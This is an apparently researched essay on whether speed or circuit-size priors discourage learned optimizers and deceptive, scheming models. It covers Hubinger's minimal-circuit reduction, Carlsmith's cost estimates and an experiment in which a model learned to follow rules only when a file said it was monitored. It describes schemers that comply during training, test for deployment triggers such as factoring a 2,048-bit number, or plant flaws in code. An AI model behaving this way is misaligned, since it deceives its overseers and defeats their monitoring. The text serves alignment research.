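A table of stored answers grows with every answer, while the search program stays the same size. Kt adds 30 bits for the search's entire runtime, so the table reaches the size of the search only one or two answers later than it does under K. Circuit size counts each of the billion operations, so the table has to grow to a billion bits before it is as large as the search.

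Under a time limit, a policy is either ruled out or judged on length alone. If the limit is 2^25 steps per query, brute force is too slow for any M. A search that tests only 2^10 candidates takes 2^20 steps, which is within the limit, so it is preferred once M reaches 11.

Pruning to 2^10 candidates also lowers the break-even point under circuit size a thousandfold, to about 52,000 answers. Under Kt it saves 10 bits, so a pruning rule that takes more than 10 bits to write down increases the total. Under circuit size, a rule that needs thousands of gates would easily save more gates than it adds. A proportional time penalty therefore favours searches that contain a lot of domain knowledge, while a logarithmic penalty may favour crude ones.

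The figure of 54 million assumes one gate per stored bit. Since s gates can encode on the order of s × log s bits, a more efficient circuit might raise the break-even point to around 2 billion. If the answers do share some structure that 10,000 gates of heuristics can capture, the heuristics need fewer gates than brute-force search however many inputs there are. A search circuit can therefore be smaller than a lookup table without being the smallest policy. Under Kt, the same heuristics take more than 10,000 bits, compared with 230 for search.

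Demski made a related estimate for the smallest circuit that computes a policy. He had expected this circuit to contain something like a compressed record of a search's results, and never to run the search itself. The objection was that a circuit can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, with on the order of t^2 gates, so it can run a search. Demski then reasoned that memorizing the answer to every possible input takes a circuit whose size is exponential in the length of the input. If the search also takes exponential time, the two circuits are about the same size, so searching makes the circuit smaller only if it runs faster than that.

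The search in the worked example takes 54 million steps, a little under 2^26, and inputs of m bits give 2^m possible questions. With one gate per step, the smallest circuit would switch from storing answers to searching for them at inputs of about 26 bits. If simulating the search squared the number of gates, the switch would come at about 56 bits. Circuits that Demski calls "roughly tied" can therefore differ greatly in size, although any search that takes less than exponential time must need the smaller circuit once inputs are long enough. The estimate assumes that the circuit has to answer every possible input. A policy that only needs to fit a limited training set can store far fewer answers.

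### Chess endgame tables

Chess programmers face this choice in practice. An endgame table lists the outcome of every position with a given set of pieces, assuming perfect play. A generator builds the table by working backwards from checkmate. It marks the positions in which one side is mated, then those in which a player can deliver mate in one move, then those in which every move lets the opponent deliver mate. It continues backwards in this way until it finds no new positions to mark.

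The rules stay the same as pieces are added, but the tables grow by a factor of 100 or more per piece. In the widely used Syzygy format, they take up about 1 gigabyte for five pieces, 160 gigabytes for six and 18.4 terabytes for seven. In the 2026 forum thread *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, a programmer who posts as syzygy published a generator for eight pieces and estimated that the complete set would take up 1.5 to 2 petabytes. The generator's main loop, posted later in the thread, is about ten lines long, though it calls longer routines. The programmer expects the full computation to take "many decades" on one powerful desktop machine.

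A rough calculation shows how much the measures differ. Assume that the generator has a million bits of code and runs for 60 years at 10^11 operations per second, or about 2 × 10^20 operations. A crude policy could rerun the whole computation for each position it is asked about. Under Kt, the 60 years add only 67 bits to the million bits of code, so the policy is more than ten billion times smaller than the finished table, which has about 1.6 × 10^16 bits. Under circuit size, the policy is about 12,000 times larger than the table. Neither K nor Kt counts the terabytes of disk space that the generator needs while it runs.

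A fairer form of search would solve only the given position. At the same speed, it would beat the full table under circuit size if it took less than about two days. The 2012 program FinalGen works this way, but only for endings in which each side has exactly one piece besides king and pawns. According to Lichess' *Op1*, an announcement by the free chess site, FinalGen was the first program to resolve a famous ending from the 1984 match between Karpov and Kasparov. FinalGen has to generate each position from scratch, whereas the site's new table gives the result by lookup.

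That table takes up 63 tebibytes and covers only eight-piece positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn block each other's path. Such positions make up 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach. A policy that looked these up and searched for the rest would cut its average search time roughly in half. This would lower a measure based on average time but not circuit size, because the circuit would contain the gates for both the table and the search.

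### When a runtime penalty removes the advantage

Runtime penalties remove the advantage of brute-force search for a single answer if the measure is Kt or circuit size, or if a time limit rules the search out. Under S_Fast, search keeps its advantage once the answer is long enough. Under Kt, search keeps its advantage when it can skip most candidates with little extra code, or when the policy needs more than a handful of unrelated answers. With varied inputs, Kt ranks policies almost as K does, so the speed prior gives little reason to expect lookup policies instead of learned search.

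A penalty proportional to runtime is a much stronger obstacle to search. If the penalty is on circuit size, brute-force search needs a larger circuit than a table of stored answers until the table needs about as many gates as the search has operations. Even then, heuristics can be smaller than the search. Efficient search can still have the smallest circuit on tasks with enough different inputs. Hubinger and colleagues' hypothesis that time penalties disfavour learned optimizers is therefore most plausible for proportional penalties and tight time limits, and for tasks that a modest set of heuristics can handle.

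## Whether a runtime penalty rules out learned or deceptive optimizers

Even if the smallest circuit for a task is a learned optimizer, it need not pursue a goal of its own. In *Open question* (2018), Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit could have one. He called a system a "daemon" if it has its own goal and solves the trainers' problem only as a means to that goal.

Daemons are a concern when someone searches for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past and then relies on its future predictions. A daemon could predict well because it has worked out that the search discards bad predictors, but under other conditions its predictions might serve its own goal. Christiano was fairly convinced that the Solomonoff prior has this problem, because it doesn't limit how long programs can run. He suspected that selecting purely for computational efficiency would avoid it.

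### Removing needless computation

The question is whether the minimal circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. A problem specifies how often each input occurs and how outputs are scored. A circuit solves the problem if its expected score reaches a chosen threshold, and the minimal circuit is the one that does so with the fewest gates.

Christiano's intuition is that a daemon contains gates the problem does not require. Some of its gates must compute whether to predict well, and throughout training the result is "yes". Replacing those gates with a constant "yes" makes the circuit smaller, leaves its predictions in training unchanged, and prevents it from ever choosing to predict badly. Alternatively, some part of the daemon must solve the problem, and that part is itself a smaller circuit.

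The intuition is hard to turn into a proof. Words such as "daemon" and "optimization" have no agreed definition. A circuit's reasoning about goals may also be too entangled with the rest of the circuit to separate, and in an extreme case the daemon may be cryptographically scrambled. No efficient procedure can turn every scrambled circuit into a smaller one that still solves the problem, so a proof cannot simply describe how to trim a given daemon, although the smaller circuit may still exist. The question also needs a restriction, because a circuit that accurately predicts a scheming person may have to reproduce the scheming.

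Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that the smallest circuit can never be a learned optimizer, which is a broader claim than Christiano's suspicion. A maze solver is an optimizer, but it does not reason about why it should solve mazes. The break-even calculations for many inputs therefore count against the broader conjecture but settle nothing about daemons. Christiano thought the question had little practical importance, because almost all realistic learning procedures strongly favour simplicity, but he expected that answering it would produce concepts useful for harder problems.

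### Hubinger's reduction

Trimming fails, according to Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), if the smallest circuit for a task has to learn while it runs. An example is a task of the form "classify this picture, given these labelled pictures", in which every input brings its own training data. Hubinger's argument has five steps:

1. Take a set of tasks for which the minimal circuit searches for a model that fits the data it receives and then runs that model.
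2. Suppose that on one of these tasks the search finds a deceptive model.
3. Combine the whole set into a single task, which draws one of the original tasks at random, presents it and scores the result by that task's rules.
4. A circuit reaches the required score on the combined task exactly when it reaches the same average score on the original set. Both conditions pick out the same minimal circuit.
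5. Whenever the draw lands on the troublesome task, this circuit finds the deceptive model and runs it. The minimal circuit for a single task can therefore behave deceptively.

Formally, each task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of where each action leads, and a reward at every step. Let J_i(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect in task i. If the combined task draws each of n tasks with equal probability, then

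J(π) = (1/n) × Σ J_i(π).

The states of the combined task are all the states of the original tasks, with labels that keep them distinct, and the probability of moving from one original task to another is zero.

Christiano's trimming does not work here because no gates are used only for deception. The circuit's gates carry out a search and then simulate whatever model the search found. The deceptive model exists only as data while the circuit runs, and on another task the same gates would simulate an honest model. Removing those gates would ruin the circuit's performance on every task.

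The argument assumes that some natural set of tasks has a minimal circuit that learns, and that learning produces a deceptive model on at least one of those tasks. A circuit with as few gates as possible could find a deceptive model even if deception takes extra computation, because the gates used for the search also count, and the fastest search does not necessarily look for the fastest policy.

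Suppose a search tests candidate models in order of length and, to use invented figures, two models fit the data equally well. One is 20 bits long and takes a million steps to run, and the other is 40 bits long and takes a thousand. To find the short model, the search tests about 2^20 candidates for up to a million steps each, or about 10^12 steps. To find the fast model, it tests about 2^40 candidates for up to a thousand steps each, or about 10^15 steps. Running the fast model then saves less than a million steps, so a circuit that finds and runs the fast model is about a thousand times larger than one that finds and runs the short model.

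Levin's universal search, which is optimal up to a constant factor, would also stop at the short model, because its Kt is lower, at about 40 bits against 50. A penalty proportional to runtime can therefore select a circuit whose own search penalizes runtime only logarithmically. This reverses Christiano's earlier example, in which a weak outer penalty led to a stronger inner one.

If the inner search favours simple models, Hubinger expects some of them to be deceptive. Many short programs are powerful optimizers with very simple goals, and most simple goals are not the ones the trainers intended. Being selected would help some of these optimizers pursue their goals, so they would do well in training.

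Hubinger calls the difficulty of passing a safety guarantee from the outer selection to the inner search "forwarding the guarantee". *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* (2022), a literature review, treats it as the central problem for this use of speed priors. The review describes an attempt to study the problem with a toy search that repeatedly adds new programs to a list and runs all of them a little further. Changing the number of steps the programs run between additions changes how much the search favors fast programs over those early in the list. The results varied too abruptly to show how to make the inner search prefer fast programs.

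### Could the circuit contain the answers instead?

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, asked why the minimal circuit would learn a policy instead of containing it. People train image classifiers because they cannot write good ones by hand, but a handwritten classifier would be faster because it would skip the training. The minimal circuit does not depend on anybody knowing how to find it, so it could identify its task and then run a finished policy for that task. Shah's objection extends Christiano's intuition from reasoning about goals to search in general, since any search that always ends in the same result can be replaced with that result.

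Hubinger replied that finished policies take up gates too. A circuit that stores them needs more gates for every additional task, while a learning procedure stays the same size. His example was finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex function, one whose graph is bowl-shaped. He would be surprised if anything were faster than a method like gradient descent over all such functions, and he thought that even for a large finite set, looking up the answer could take longer than calculating it. Shah agreed that a table cannot handle infinitely many inputs but pointed out that real systems face finitely many. He expected the fastest solution to be a combination of very good heuristics even in the infinite case.

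The earlier gate counts support Hubinger's argument when the alternative is a plain lookup table, but not when it is a set of heuristics. The convex example is also too simple for his purpose. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum, so gradient descent cannot settle on an answer that looks right and later turns out wrong. The reduction requires tasks on which several models fit the data but behave differently afterwards.

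A commenter then pointed out that the proof would still hold if "deceptive" were replaced with any other property of a circuit's behaviour, such as "sometimes outputs the number 7". The proof also doesn't require the circuit to search. It shows that if the minimal circuit for a set of tasks has some property on one of the tasks, then some single task has a minimal circuit with that property. The converse is trivial, because a single task is a set with one member, so the reduction shows that two open questions are equivalent. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than his use of it, and said that he had described the search to make the assumptions plausible.

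So the reduction shows that a proof of safety for minimal circuits would have to cover tasks that require learning, including whatever models the learning finds, but it does not produce a task whose minimal circuit is deceptive. The need to cover those models is a real obstacle because Christiano's trimming argument does not address them. But how likely a minimal circuit is to be deceptive depends entirely on the two assumptions, which Hubinger supports with informal arguments. He also concedes that the circuit is in a sense doing its best to find a policy that solves the problem. Such a circuit might run a daemon but would not be one itself.

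### Extra reasoning in a deceptive model

In deceptive alignment, a model behaves as its trainers want during training in order to pursue a different goal later. Carlsmith calls such models schemers. A schemer must get from its own goal to the conclusion that it should comply for now, a step an honest model can skip. Shavit's *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) compares three programs with the same optimizer and knowledge of the world.

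| Program | Goals and tests it must store | Extra work each time it runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | a close match to the training objective | none |
| Simple deceptive | the simplest possible goal | working out that it should comply, and with what |
| Fast deceptive | both goals and a test for deployment | running the test |

The fast deceptive program pursues the training objective until it detects a sign that training is over, such as the factors of a 2,048-bit number that nobody can yet factor. It is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest program, so it scores worse under any mixture of the length and runtime penalties. The simple deceptive program is shorter than the honest one but slower. Which of these two scores better depends on whether storing a fact adds a larger penalty than working it out again on every run.

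Shavit expected that, for most reasonable weightings of length against time, storing a fact would add less to a program's total penalty than rediscovering it by search. A program that searches must consider several other candidates, and considering fewer of them requires more built-in knowledge. He called this intuition vague and invited others to test it. A commenter also doubted that gradient descent would produce an optimizer whose goal can be swapped for another, as in all three programs. Shavit answered that if the goal is spread over many heuristics, a second goal takes up even more space, which strengthens the case against deception.

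His intuition holds for circuit size but can fail for Kt. Take a model that spends 2^40 steps on its task, and let it rediscover a 20-bit fact by testing 2^20 candidates for 2^10 steps each. This adds 2^30 steps, or about 0.1% of the total. Under Kt, the extra time costs about 0.0014 bits, while storing the fact would cost 20. The logarithm applies to the total runtime, so a computation much shorter than the rest is practically free. A circuit would need a billion extra operations to save at most a few dozen gates. (The earlier calculations showed no such saving because the search there took up nearly all the runtime. A learned optimizer that already searches for other reasons doesn't need new search code either.)

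Hubinger gave three replies to the general argument in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022). One is that a model with memory can cache the training objective, working it out once and looking it up afterwards. This removes most of the runtime penalty, but it may also remove the simplicity advantage, since a model that stores the objective in its weights resembles the fast deceptive program in the table. Memory that persists between episodes outside the weights is a bigger problem. Shavit accepted that speed priors stop making sense in that case, because the model can spread the computation for one conclusion over all later episodes.

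Hubinger's second reply is that a speed prior needs a simplicity term, because without one it may select a table of memorized answers. With one, the honest model's time savings must outweigh the penalty for its longer description, and it is hard to know whether they do. His remaining reply is the reduction, in which a model that searches for its own algorithms may select simple ones, however strongly training favored fast ones.

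### How large the costs are

Carlsmith separates the extra reasoning into three activities. A schemer has to decide to comply in training and check whether it is time to stop complying. It may also work against its trainers during training, for instance by planting flaws in code, which requires hiding what it did. He thinks deciding to comply is fairly easy. Checking for an opportunity looks harder, because trainers may set traps and the model has to repeat the check. Sabotage during training is harder still, but a schemer doesn't have to attempt it.

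He estimates how much computation the first decision alone takes by imagining a network that performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input. If the decision takes ten of these steps and the model starts its task only afterwards, the decision takes about 0.1% of the computation.

On the other hand, a schemer can have a simpler goal, which may take fewer parameters to represent. Carlsmith estimates the saving for a model with a trillion parameters. If 1% of them represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, one such concept takes at most a million parameters, or 0.0001% of the model. This overstates the saving, because the schemer has to represent honesty anyway in order to imitate it. It saves only what it would take to connect the concept to its motivation. If the model has 2^50 concepts and marks its goal by pointing to one of them, an average pointer needs no more than 50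 bits, which at one bit per parameter is one twenty-billionth of the model. Pointing to a complex concept may also take no more bits than pointing to a simple one, in which case the schemer saves nothing.

Carlsmith concludes that the runtime cost probably outweighs the simplicity gain, although both may be too small to matter. His comparison gives a percentage of runtime about the same importance as that percentage of parameters. Circuit size treats them in roughly this way, but Kt does not. If a schemer's program is d bits shorter and takes a fraction e more time, it has the lower Kt whenever

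d > log2(1 + e).

An extra 0.1% of runtime adds only 0.0014 bits to Kt, so a 50-bit saving from a simpler goal far outweighs it. The schemer would still have the lower Kt if it spent several hundred trillion times as long reasoning about its goals as working on its task. The speed argument against schemers therefore requires a much steeper penalty than Levin's. If the simpler goal saves no bits, the honest model has the lower Kt, but the gap is so small that almost any other difference would matter more.

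Carlsmith says his estimate could be too high if the model reasons about its goals in parallel with its work on the task, or remembers its earlier decision to do well in training. He adds that gradient descent might keep a remembered decision but discard the goal that led to it, which would turn a schemer into something more honest. Training may also be too imprecise for a difference of 0.1% to matter, since it depends so much on other choices, such as when to stop.

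The effect of a time limit also depends on how training imposes it. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (Colognese, 2022) distinguishes a cap on the computation available for any one input from a penalty on the average. Suppose hard inputs need 1,000 steps and easy ones 100. A cap of 1,000 steps leaves a deceptive model no spare steps on hard inputs but 900 on each easy one. A penalty on the average discourages extra steps on both. Shavit proposed raising a cap slowly until the model succeeds, arguing that an honest program needs no more time than a deceptive one that must solve the same task. That argument also holds only for inputs that use up the whole allowance.

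### When fast programs fail on new inputs

A penalty strong enough to remove deceptive reasoning may also remove computation that the model will need later. In the colliding-spheres example from *Musings on the Speed Prior*, a model learns to predict perfect spheres bouncing around in a box. During training, most spheres collide only with their near neighbours. The simplest program checks every pair for collisions, because a rule that covers only neighbours takes longer to state. A faster program checks only neighbours. With 1,000 spheres that each have ten neighbours, it checks 5,000 pairs instead of 499,500, or about 1% as many, and makes few mistakes until the spheres start to mix.

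Unrolled loops fail in a similar way. A maze solver can repeat "spread outward by one step" until it reaches the exit, whatever the size of the maze. If no training maze needs more than 500 repetitions, a program can instead contain 500 copies of the instruction and omit the test for whether to continue. This program is slightly faster than the loop, but it fails on any maze that needs more than 500 repetitions. Circuits have no loops, so they have to work this way, and the smallest circuit for the training mazes has no gates for a 501st repetition.

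In the extreme case, the penalty favors memorization. Hubinger argues that a strong enough penalty on circuit depth or runtime selects a table that contains only the training examples. A commenter objected that a table is not always the shallowest circuit. Finding one of n entries takes a depth of about log n, whereas checking whether a number is odd requires only its last bit, however many numbers there are. Hubinger replied that he was assuming tasks too hard for such shallow circuits. The commenter also suggested counting wire length. In three-dimensional space, the distance to a table's entries grows roughly with the cube root of their number. A table with a trillion entries would need about 40 layers of gates but span about 10,000 units of distance, so large tables would no longer avoid most of the penalty.

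A penalty on circuit size is less likely to favour memorization, because every stored answer takes gates. Hubinger expected a model trained under this penalty to handle spheres at new positions within a neighbourhood, and to learn the general rule if the training data included enough mixing. Nobody needs to choose how to weigh length against time, since the number of gates reflects both. But he knew of no reason why this particular weighting should prevent deception.

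Testing whether a model generalizes would only partly filter out lookup tables. Colognese proposed rejecting models that fail on additional test data. A commenter replied that most models that pass would be the same tables with just enough new entries to pass. This seems right if the speed preference is extreme and the test set is small. Tests drawn fresh from a large space would be much harder to pass this way.

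Whether a preference for speed helps prediction also depends on the subject. Hubinger notes that the basic equations of particle physics fit on one page but are extremely slow to simulate, and there is no sign that nature uses physicists' shortcuts. A simplicity prior predicts such laws better than a speed prior. Living things may be different, because evolution selected them to save energy and fast computation tends to use less of it. The human brain has a large memory and slow serial processing, and people generalize well, so a preference for speed need not prevent generalization. However, the brain also benefits from much inherited structure that a speed prior alone would not provide.

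### What each measure predicts

The table applies the four measures to a training process that finds the best-scoring program among those that perform equally well on the training inputs. In the row for K, the score is the program's length. The time ceiling stands for K^T.

| Measure | Does a learned optimizer appear? | How does it search? | Is deception penalized? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K | Yes, once the answers or heuristics would be longer than the search program | Crudely; there is no reason to be efficient | No. Extra reasoning is free, and a simpler goal is an advantage |
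| Kt | Almost as readily as under K when inputs vary; brute force loses for a single answer | It skips candidates only if the code for doing so is short | Barely. Doubling the runtime costs one bit |
| Circuit size | Only with very many different inputs that heuristics cannot cover | Efficiently, with much built-in knowledge; it may learn at runtime | Yes, in proportion to the extra operations, but not reliably in models that an inner search finds |
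| Hard time ceiling | If a search fits within the limit and is shorter than the alternatives | Just efficiently enough to finish in time | Only on inputs that need nearly all the available time |

Circuit size is the only measure here that discourages both brute-force search and deceptive reasoning on every input. It also fits least well with programs that repeat a general procedure as many times as a new problem requires. Replacing K with Kt does little to answer the concerns about the Solomonoff prior.

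The entries on deception compare finished programs and ignore the order in which training finds them. Gradient descent might reach an honest model first and never leave it, or it might reach a schemer first and the gradient might be too weak to change it. The entries also assume that a learned optimizer can hold a goal separately from its methods.

### Reasoning models and scheming since 2025

Most of these arguments date from before reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Carlsmith's network had to do everything in a fixed number of layers. A reasoning model passes through its layers again for each word it writes, and it can write thousands of words on a problem. A few sentences about its own goals would be a small part of the total.

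*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) argues that runtime penalties probably do not matter for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. It gives a 75% probability to the prediction that, if such a model began training with a habit of scheming briefly at the start of its reasoning, an amount of reinforcement learning comparable to R1-Zero's would not remove the habit, even with a mild penalty on length.

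The author nevertheless lowered their estimate of the probability of scheming from about 25% to about 15% for the first AI systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold. Reasoning models already know a lot about AI training and have room to plan, yet their written reasoning in ordinary training shows no sign of scheming. The author attributes this partly to pretraining on human text, which means models start from human-like and mostly harmless reasoning. Speed may also play an indirect role, because the same weights produce both short and long reasoning. If time pressure keeps short reasoning free of schemes, the habit may carry over to long reasoning.

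A critic replied that at least one OpenAI model in training does reason at length about what its reward is, in many different environments. The critic argued that today's models don't scheme because they lack hidden long-term goals, and that longer tasks may give them such goals. The author answered that many of the examples came from environments that push models towards this behaviour. They disagree mostly about how much to infer from reasoning under that pressure, and neither relies on a runtime penalty to prevent scheming.

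*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) treats speed as one of several influences. Reinforcement learning might favour models that seek reward directly over schemers, because direct reward-seekers can skip the reasoning that connects a long-term goal to reward. It might favour collections of narrow habits even more. But schemers can also use fast habits and reason about their goals only when a situation calls for it. Scheming could then take much less computation on average than reasoning about their goals every time. Simplicity and the large number of possible long-term goals, by contrast, favour scheming.

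A fixed number of layers still limits how much reasoning a model can do without writing anything down. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can perform without interpretable intermediate steps, and they calculate upper limits on it for Google's Gemma 3 models. Such a limit forces any long chain of deceptive reasoning into text that people or other models can monitor, though it does not stop a model from scheming. According to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), a closely related measure should grow slowly as standard models get larger. It could grow a great deal in designs that reason in internal vectors instead of words, and the limit would then offer much less protection.

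*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment in which reward did not depend on the amount of reasoning. The researchers gave the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 a goal of helping as many people as possible over time, a habit of treating rules as means to an end, and knowledge of how oversight works, but no examples of scheming. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following company rules that made it less helpful, such as recommending a paid plan to customers who needed only the free one. A file indicated whether anyone was monitoring the session, and during training someone always was. The model would therefore earn the same reward whether it always complied or complied only when monitored.

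Before this training, the model followed the rules only slightly more often when monitored, by 10 percentage points in the sales setting, 18 in a setting where it had to withhold answers on sensitive topics, and 1 in a programming setting. Afterwards, the average gaps were 95, 43 and 61 points. The model explicitly cited oversight as a reason to comply in 2% to 26% of monitored episodes before the training and in 92% to 100% after it.

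A strong built-in preference for less computation should have worked against this, since a model that always complies can skip the reasoning about oversight and earn the same reward. The result is some evidence that this kind of reinforcement learning has at most a weak preference for less computation. It is weaker evidence about whether schemers arise unprompted, because the researchers chose traits from which scheming could follow. A control model without those traits showed no such gap after the same training in two of the three settings. The training also lasted only 20 steps, with no length-penalized run for comparison. In some runs the gap peaked early and then shrank, which could be due to mild pressure to drop needless reasoning or to continued reward for compliance.

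## Whether small weights mean a short program or a small circuit

Engineers fix a network's size and layout before training, and gradient descent only adjusts its weights, so it does not choose among programs of every length and speed. Vendrov (2022) argued in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* that this undermines the compression argument for learned optimizers.

### A fixed budget of computation

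Vendrov compares how people and training processes find programs. Human programmers tend to look for the shortest program that solves a problem exactly, because their time is worth more than the computer's. The program they write is often an explicit search with a simple objective. An extreme case is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting procedure, but it would take about 2.4 × 10^18 shuffles on average to sort 20 different items.

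Deep learning instead starts with limits on computation and memory. Vendrov's illustrative figures are 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training adjusts the weights to give the best approximate answers within these limits, so search competes with every other use of the same computation.

In an example with invented figures, a network can perform five billion operations over 50 steps, and evaluating one candidate takes 10 steps with 20 million operations in each. The network can then evaluate at most 25 candidates, which leaves no operations for proposing them. In the units of Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, picking the best of 25 is fewer than five bits of optimization. Heuristics do better if they can narrow the choice by more than that with the same number of operations.

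Vendrov allows an exception for tasks with few regularities for heuristics to exploit, such as finding the way through randomly generated mazes. Search wastes little computation on these tasks, and even a mild preference for simplicity could tip training towards search. The argument also covers only the evaluation of candidates. A thermostat acts on the difference between the temperature and a target without weighing alternatives, and a network could pursue a goal in a similar but more elaborate way.

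johnswentworth replied that a good search spends little of its effort on enumerating candidates. It uses heuristics, and there are general methods for producing them. One is to ignore most of a problem's constraints, solve the easier problem that remains, and use the solution as a guide. In a maze without walls, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line. A solver can therefore use the straight-line distance as an estimate of how far each square is from the exit. The standard route-finding algorithm A* adds this estimate to the distance already travelled and explores the squares with the lowest total first. The same heuristic works for any start and any exit, so a network has to store it only once.

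A general search can also call itself on smaller problems. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can plan one drive from Los Angeles to Sacramento and another from Sacramento to Seattle. One procedure that accepts any pair of cities handles all three problems, so it is more compact than a separate procedure for each. One commenter added that unfamiliar situations favour general search directly, since a policy cannot have memorized responses to problems that were not in its training.

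In the comments, Vendrov accepted much of this and said he now found it substantially more likely that networks would learn something like A*, despite the computation it takes. But he thought the point about recursion applied only to networks that reuse their weights, which excludes ordinary transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Part of the disagreement was over the word "search", which he applied to A* because it may evaluate millions of candidates, but not to human problem-solving that considers a few dozen possibilities. He still rejected the claim that gradient descent favours short descriptions.

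### A ceiling on time and a price for extra layers

In an ordinary network, data pass through each layer once, from input to output, in what is called a forward pass. The network performs the same multiplications whatever its weights are, including multiplications by zero, so every function it can learn takes the same time to run. The number of layers therefore limits runtime, but there is no penalty for using more time within that limit. A speed prior's runtime term would be the same for all settings of the weights, so it would not affect comparisons between them. A search that fits into the available layers takes the same time as a heuristic that leaves most of them unused.

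Long computations can still need many weights, because each layer has its own. Suppose a maze solver spreads outward by one square per layer, and each layer needs 1,000 weights to do this. Spreading by 50 squares then takes 50,000 weights, and training has to learn the same rule 50 times. A looped network, which applies the same weights repeatedly, needs only 1,000.

The 49 extra copies may not matter if the network has spare capacity and nothing pushes its weights towards zero. Many networks, however, are trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Most modern networks are also residual, meaning that each layer adds a correction to its input, so a layer whose weights are all zero passes its input on unchanged. A policy that needs 10 steps can leave the other 40 layers at zero, while a policy that needs 50 must maintain nonzero weights in every layer despite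 the decay. Weight decay can therefore penalise policies that need more steps, even though it doesn't affect how long the network runs.

A transformer uses the same weights at every position in the text but different weights in each layer. It therefore needs no extra weights to do the same operation at a thousand positions, but it does need them to do the operation a thousand times in sequence. A reasoning model avoids this by reusing all its layers for each new word, so to that extent it is a looped network.

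*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) contains calculations that also show the effect of sharing. They constructed transformers that simulate a Turing machine. Most of the weights form an interpreter, and special tokens in front of the input hold the program. The number of layers grows with the time limit T, and the number of tokens with the memory limit S. The table gives their upper bounds, without constants, on the bits needed to describe the weights, along with the values for a 1,000-bit program with S = 10,000 and T = one billion.

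| How the weights are encoded | Upper bound | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared layers, coarse weight values, only as many program tokens as needed | program length + log S | about 1,013 bits |
| Shared layers, no further compression | order of S | order of 10,000 bits |
| Separate layers, no further compression | order of S + T | order of a billion bits |

The bound grows in proportion to runtime when the layers are separate, but not when they are shared. The last row does not prove that separate layers need so many bits, because a better code could describe one layer and record that the others are copies. Weight decay does not allow this saving, since it penalizes each copy separately.

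### Volume or small weights

Even if search is compact, that helps it in training only if training favours compact policies. johnswentworth argues that simple policies take up more of the space of possible weights. Vendrov objected with the example of a network that consists of a single square matrix. Some matrices discard part of their input and might count as simpler, but a random matrix almost never does this and generally has no description shorter than a list of its entries. The bias towards short descriptions in this network is therefore infinitesimal.

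He also argued that if the volume explanation were right, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100. The reductions he knew of in 2022 were about twofold before performance fell sharply. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, replied that even twofold would be a lot, because good solutions occupy a vastly larger region if half of the directions in which the weights can move leave the model's behaviour unchanged. He added that these directions may each combine many weights, in which case engineers can't shrink the model simply by deleting individual weights.

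*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes the learning coefficient λ, which makes this precise. The volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks roughly as ε^λ. In a model with d parameters that all matter independently, λ is d/2, and otherwise it can be much smaller. The main term in the model's complexity after n training examples is λ log n. With a million parameters and a million examples, this comes to about 10 million bits if every parameter matters independently, and 5 million if half the directions in weight space have no effect on the loss.

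This supports Bushnaq's view that flat directions make a model more compressible, but it does not connect λ to the length of the shortest program. Fifty working copies of one layer would probably constrain about fifty times as many parameters as one copy, but they add little to K.

Vendrov thought that large networks generalize because weight decay gives them a small weight norm, here the sum of the squared weights. Bushnaq suspected that low norm and low K might be nearly equivalent, and Vendrov replied that his view would depend on whether this was true. Two theorems published since suggest that the answer depends on whether the network loops.

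### Loop-free networks and circuit size

Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, studies residual networks without loops. These networks compute functions of real numbers, which circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can only approximate. Let C(f, ε) be the number of gates in the smallest circuit that computes f with a typical error of at most ε. The function f has rate γ if, for some constant c,

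C(f, ε) ≤ c × ε^(−γ).

Halving the error then multiplies the number of gates by up to 2^γ, which is 2 for γ = 1 and 16 for γ = 4. Jacot infers a γ of about 18 from how slowly language models improve with more data, so halving their error could take about 260,000 times as many gates.

The theory depends on whether γ is greater than 2. The Monte Carlo method, which estimates an average from random samples, needs four times as many samples to halve its error, so its rate is 2. Jacot calls functions with a higher rate "harder than Monte Carlo". For a fixed γ, let M(f) be the smallest number m such that C(f, ε) ≤ (m/ε)^γ for every ε. Jacot proves that if γ > 2, then

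M(f₁ + … + f_k) ≤ c_γ × [M(f₁) + … + M(f_k)],

where the constant c_γ does not depend on how many functions there are. This makes M convex up to a constant. An average of many functions with small circuits also has a fairly small circuit.

This is surprising because the obvious circuit for an average of a thousand functions contains a thousand circuits. Jacot's proof samples some of the functions instead. It uses many crude circuits to get a rough average and a few precise ones to correct it. With γ = 4, each halving of the error requires circuits 16 times larger but only an eighth as many. The most precise circuits therefore account for most of the gates, and a fixed number of them is enough.

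Convexity matters because finding the smallest circuit for a task is notoriously hard, and no known algorithm does much better than brute force. Gradual improvement has a better chance of success on a convex problem. But a gate is either in a circuit or not, which leaves nothing to adjust gradually. Jacot therefore looks for a measure of a network's weights that follows M. The simplest version is

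R_lin(θ) = Σ |θ_i| × s_i,

where θ_i is a weight and s_i is how strongly the output responds to a small change in it.

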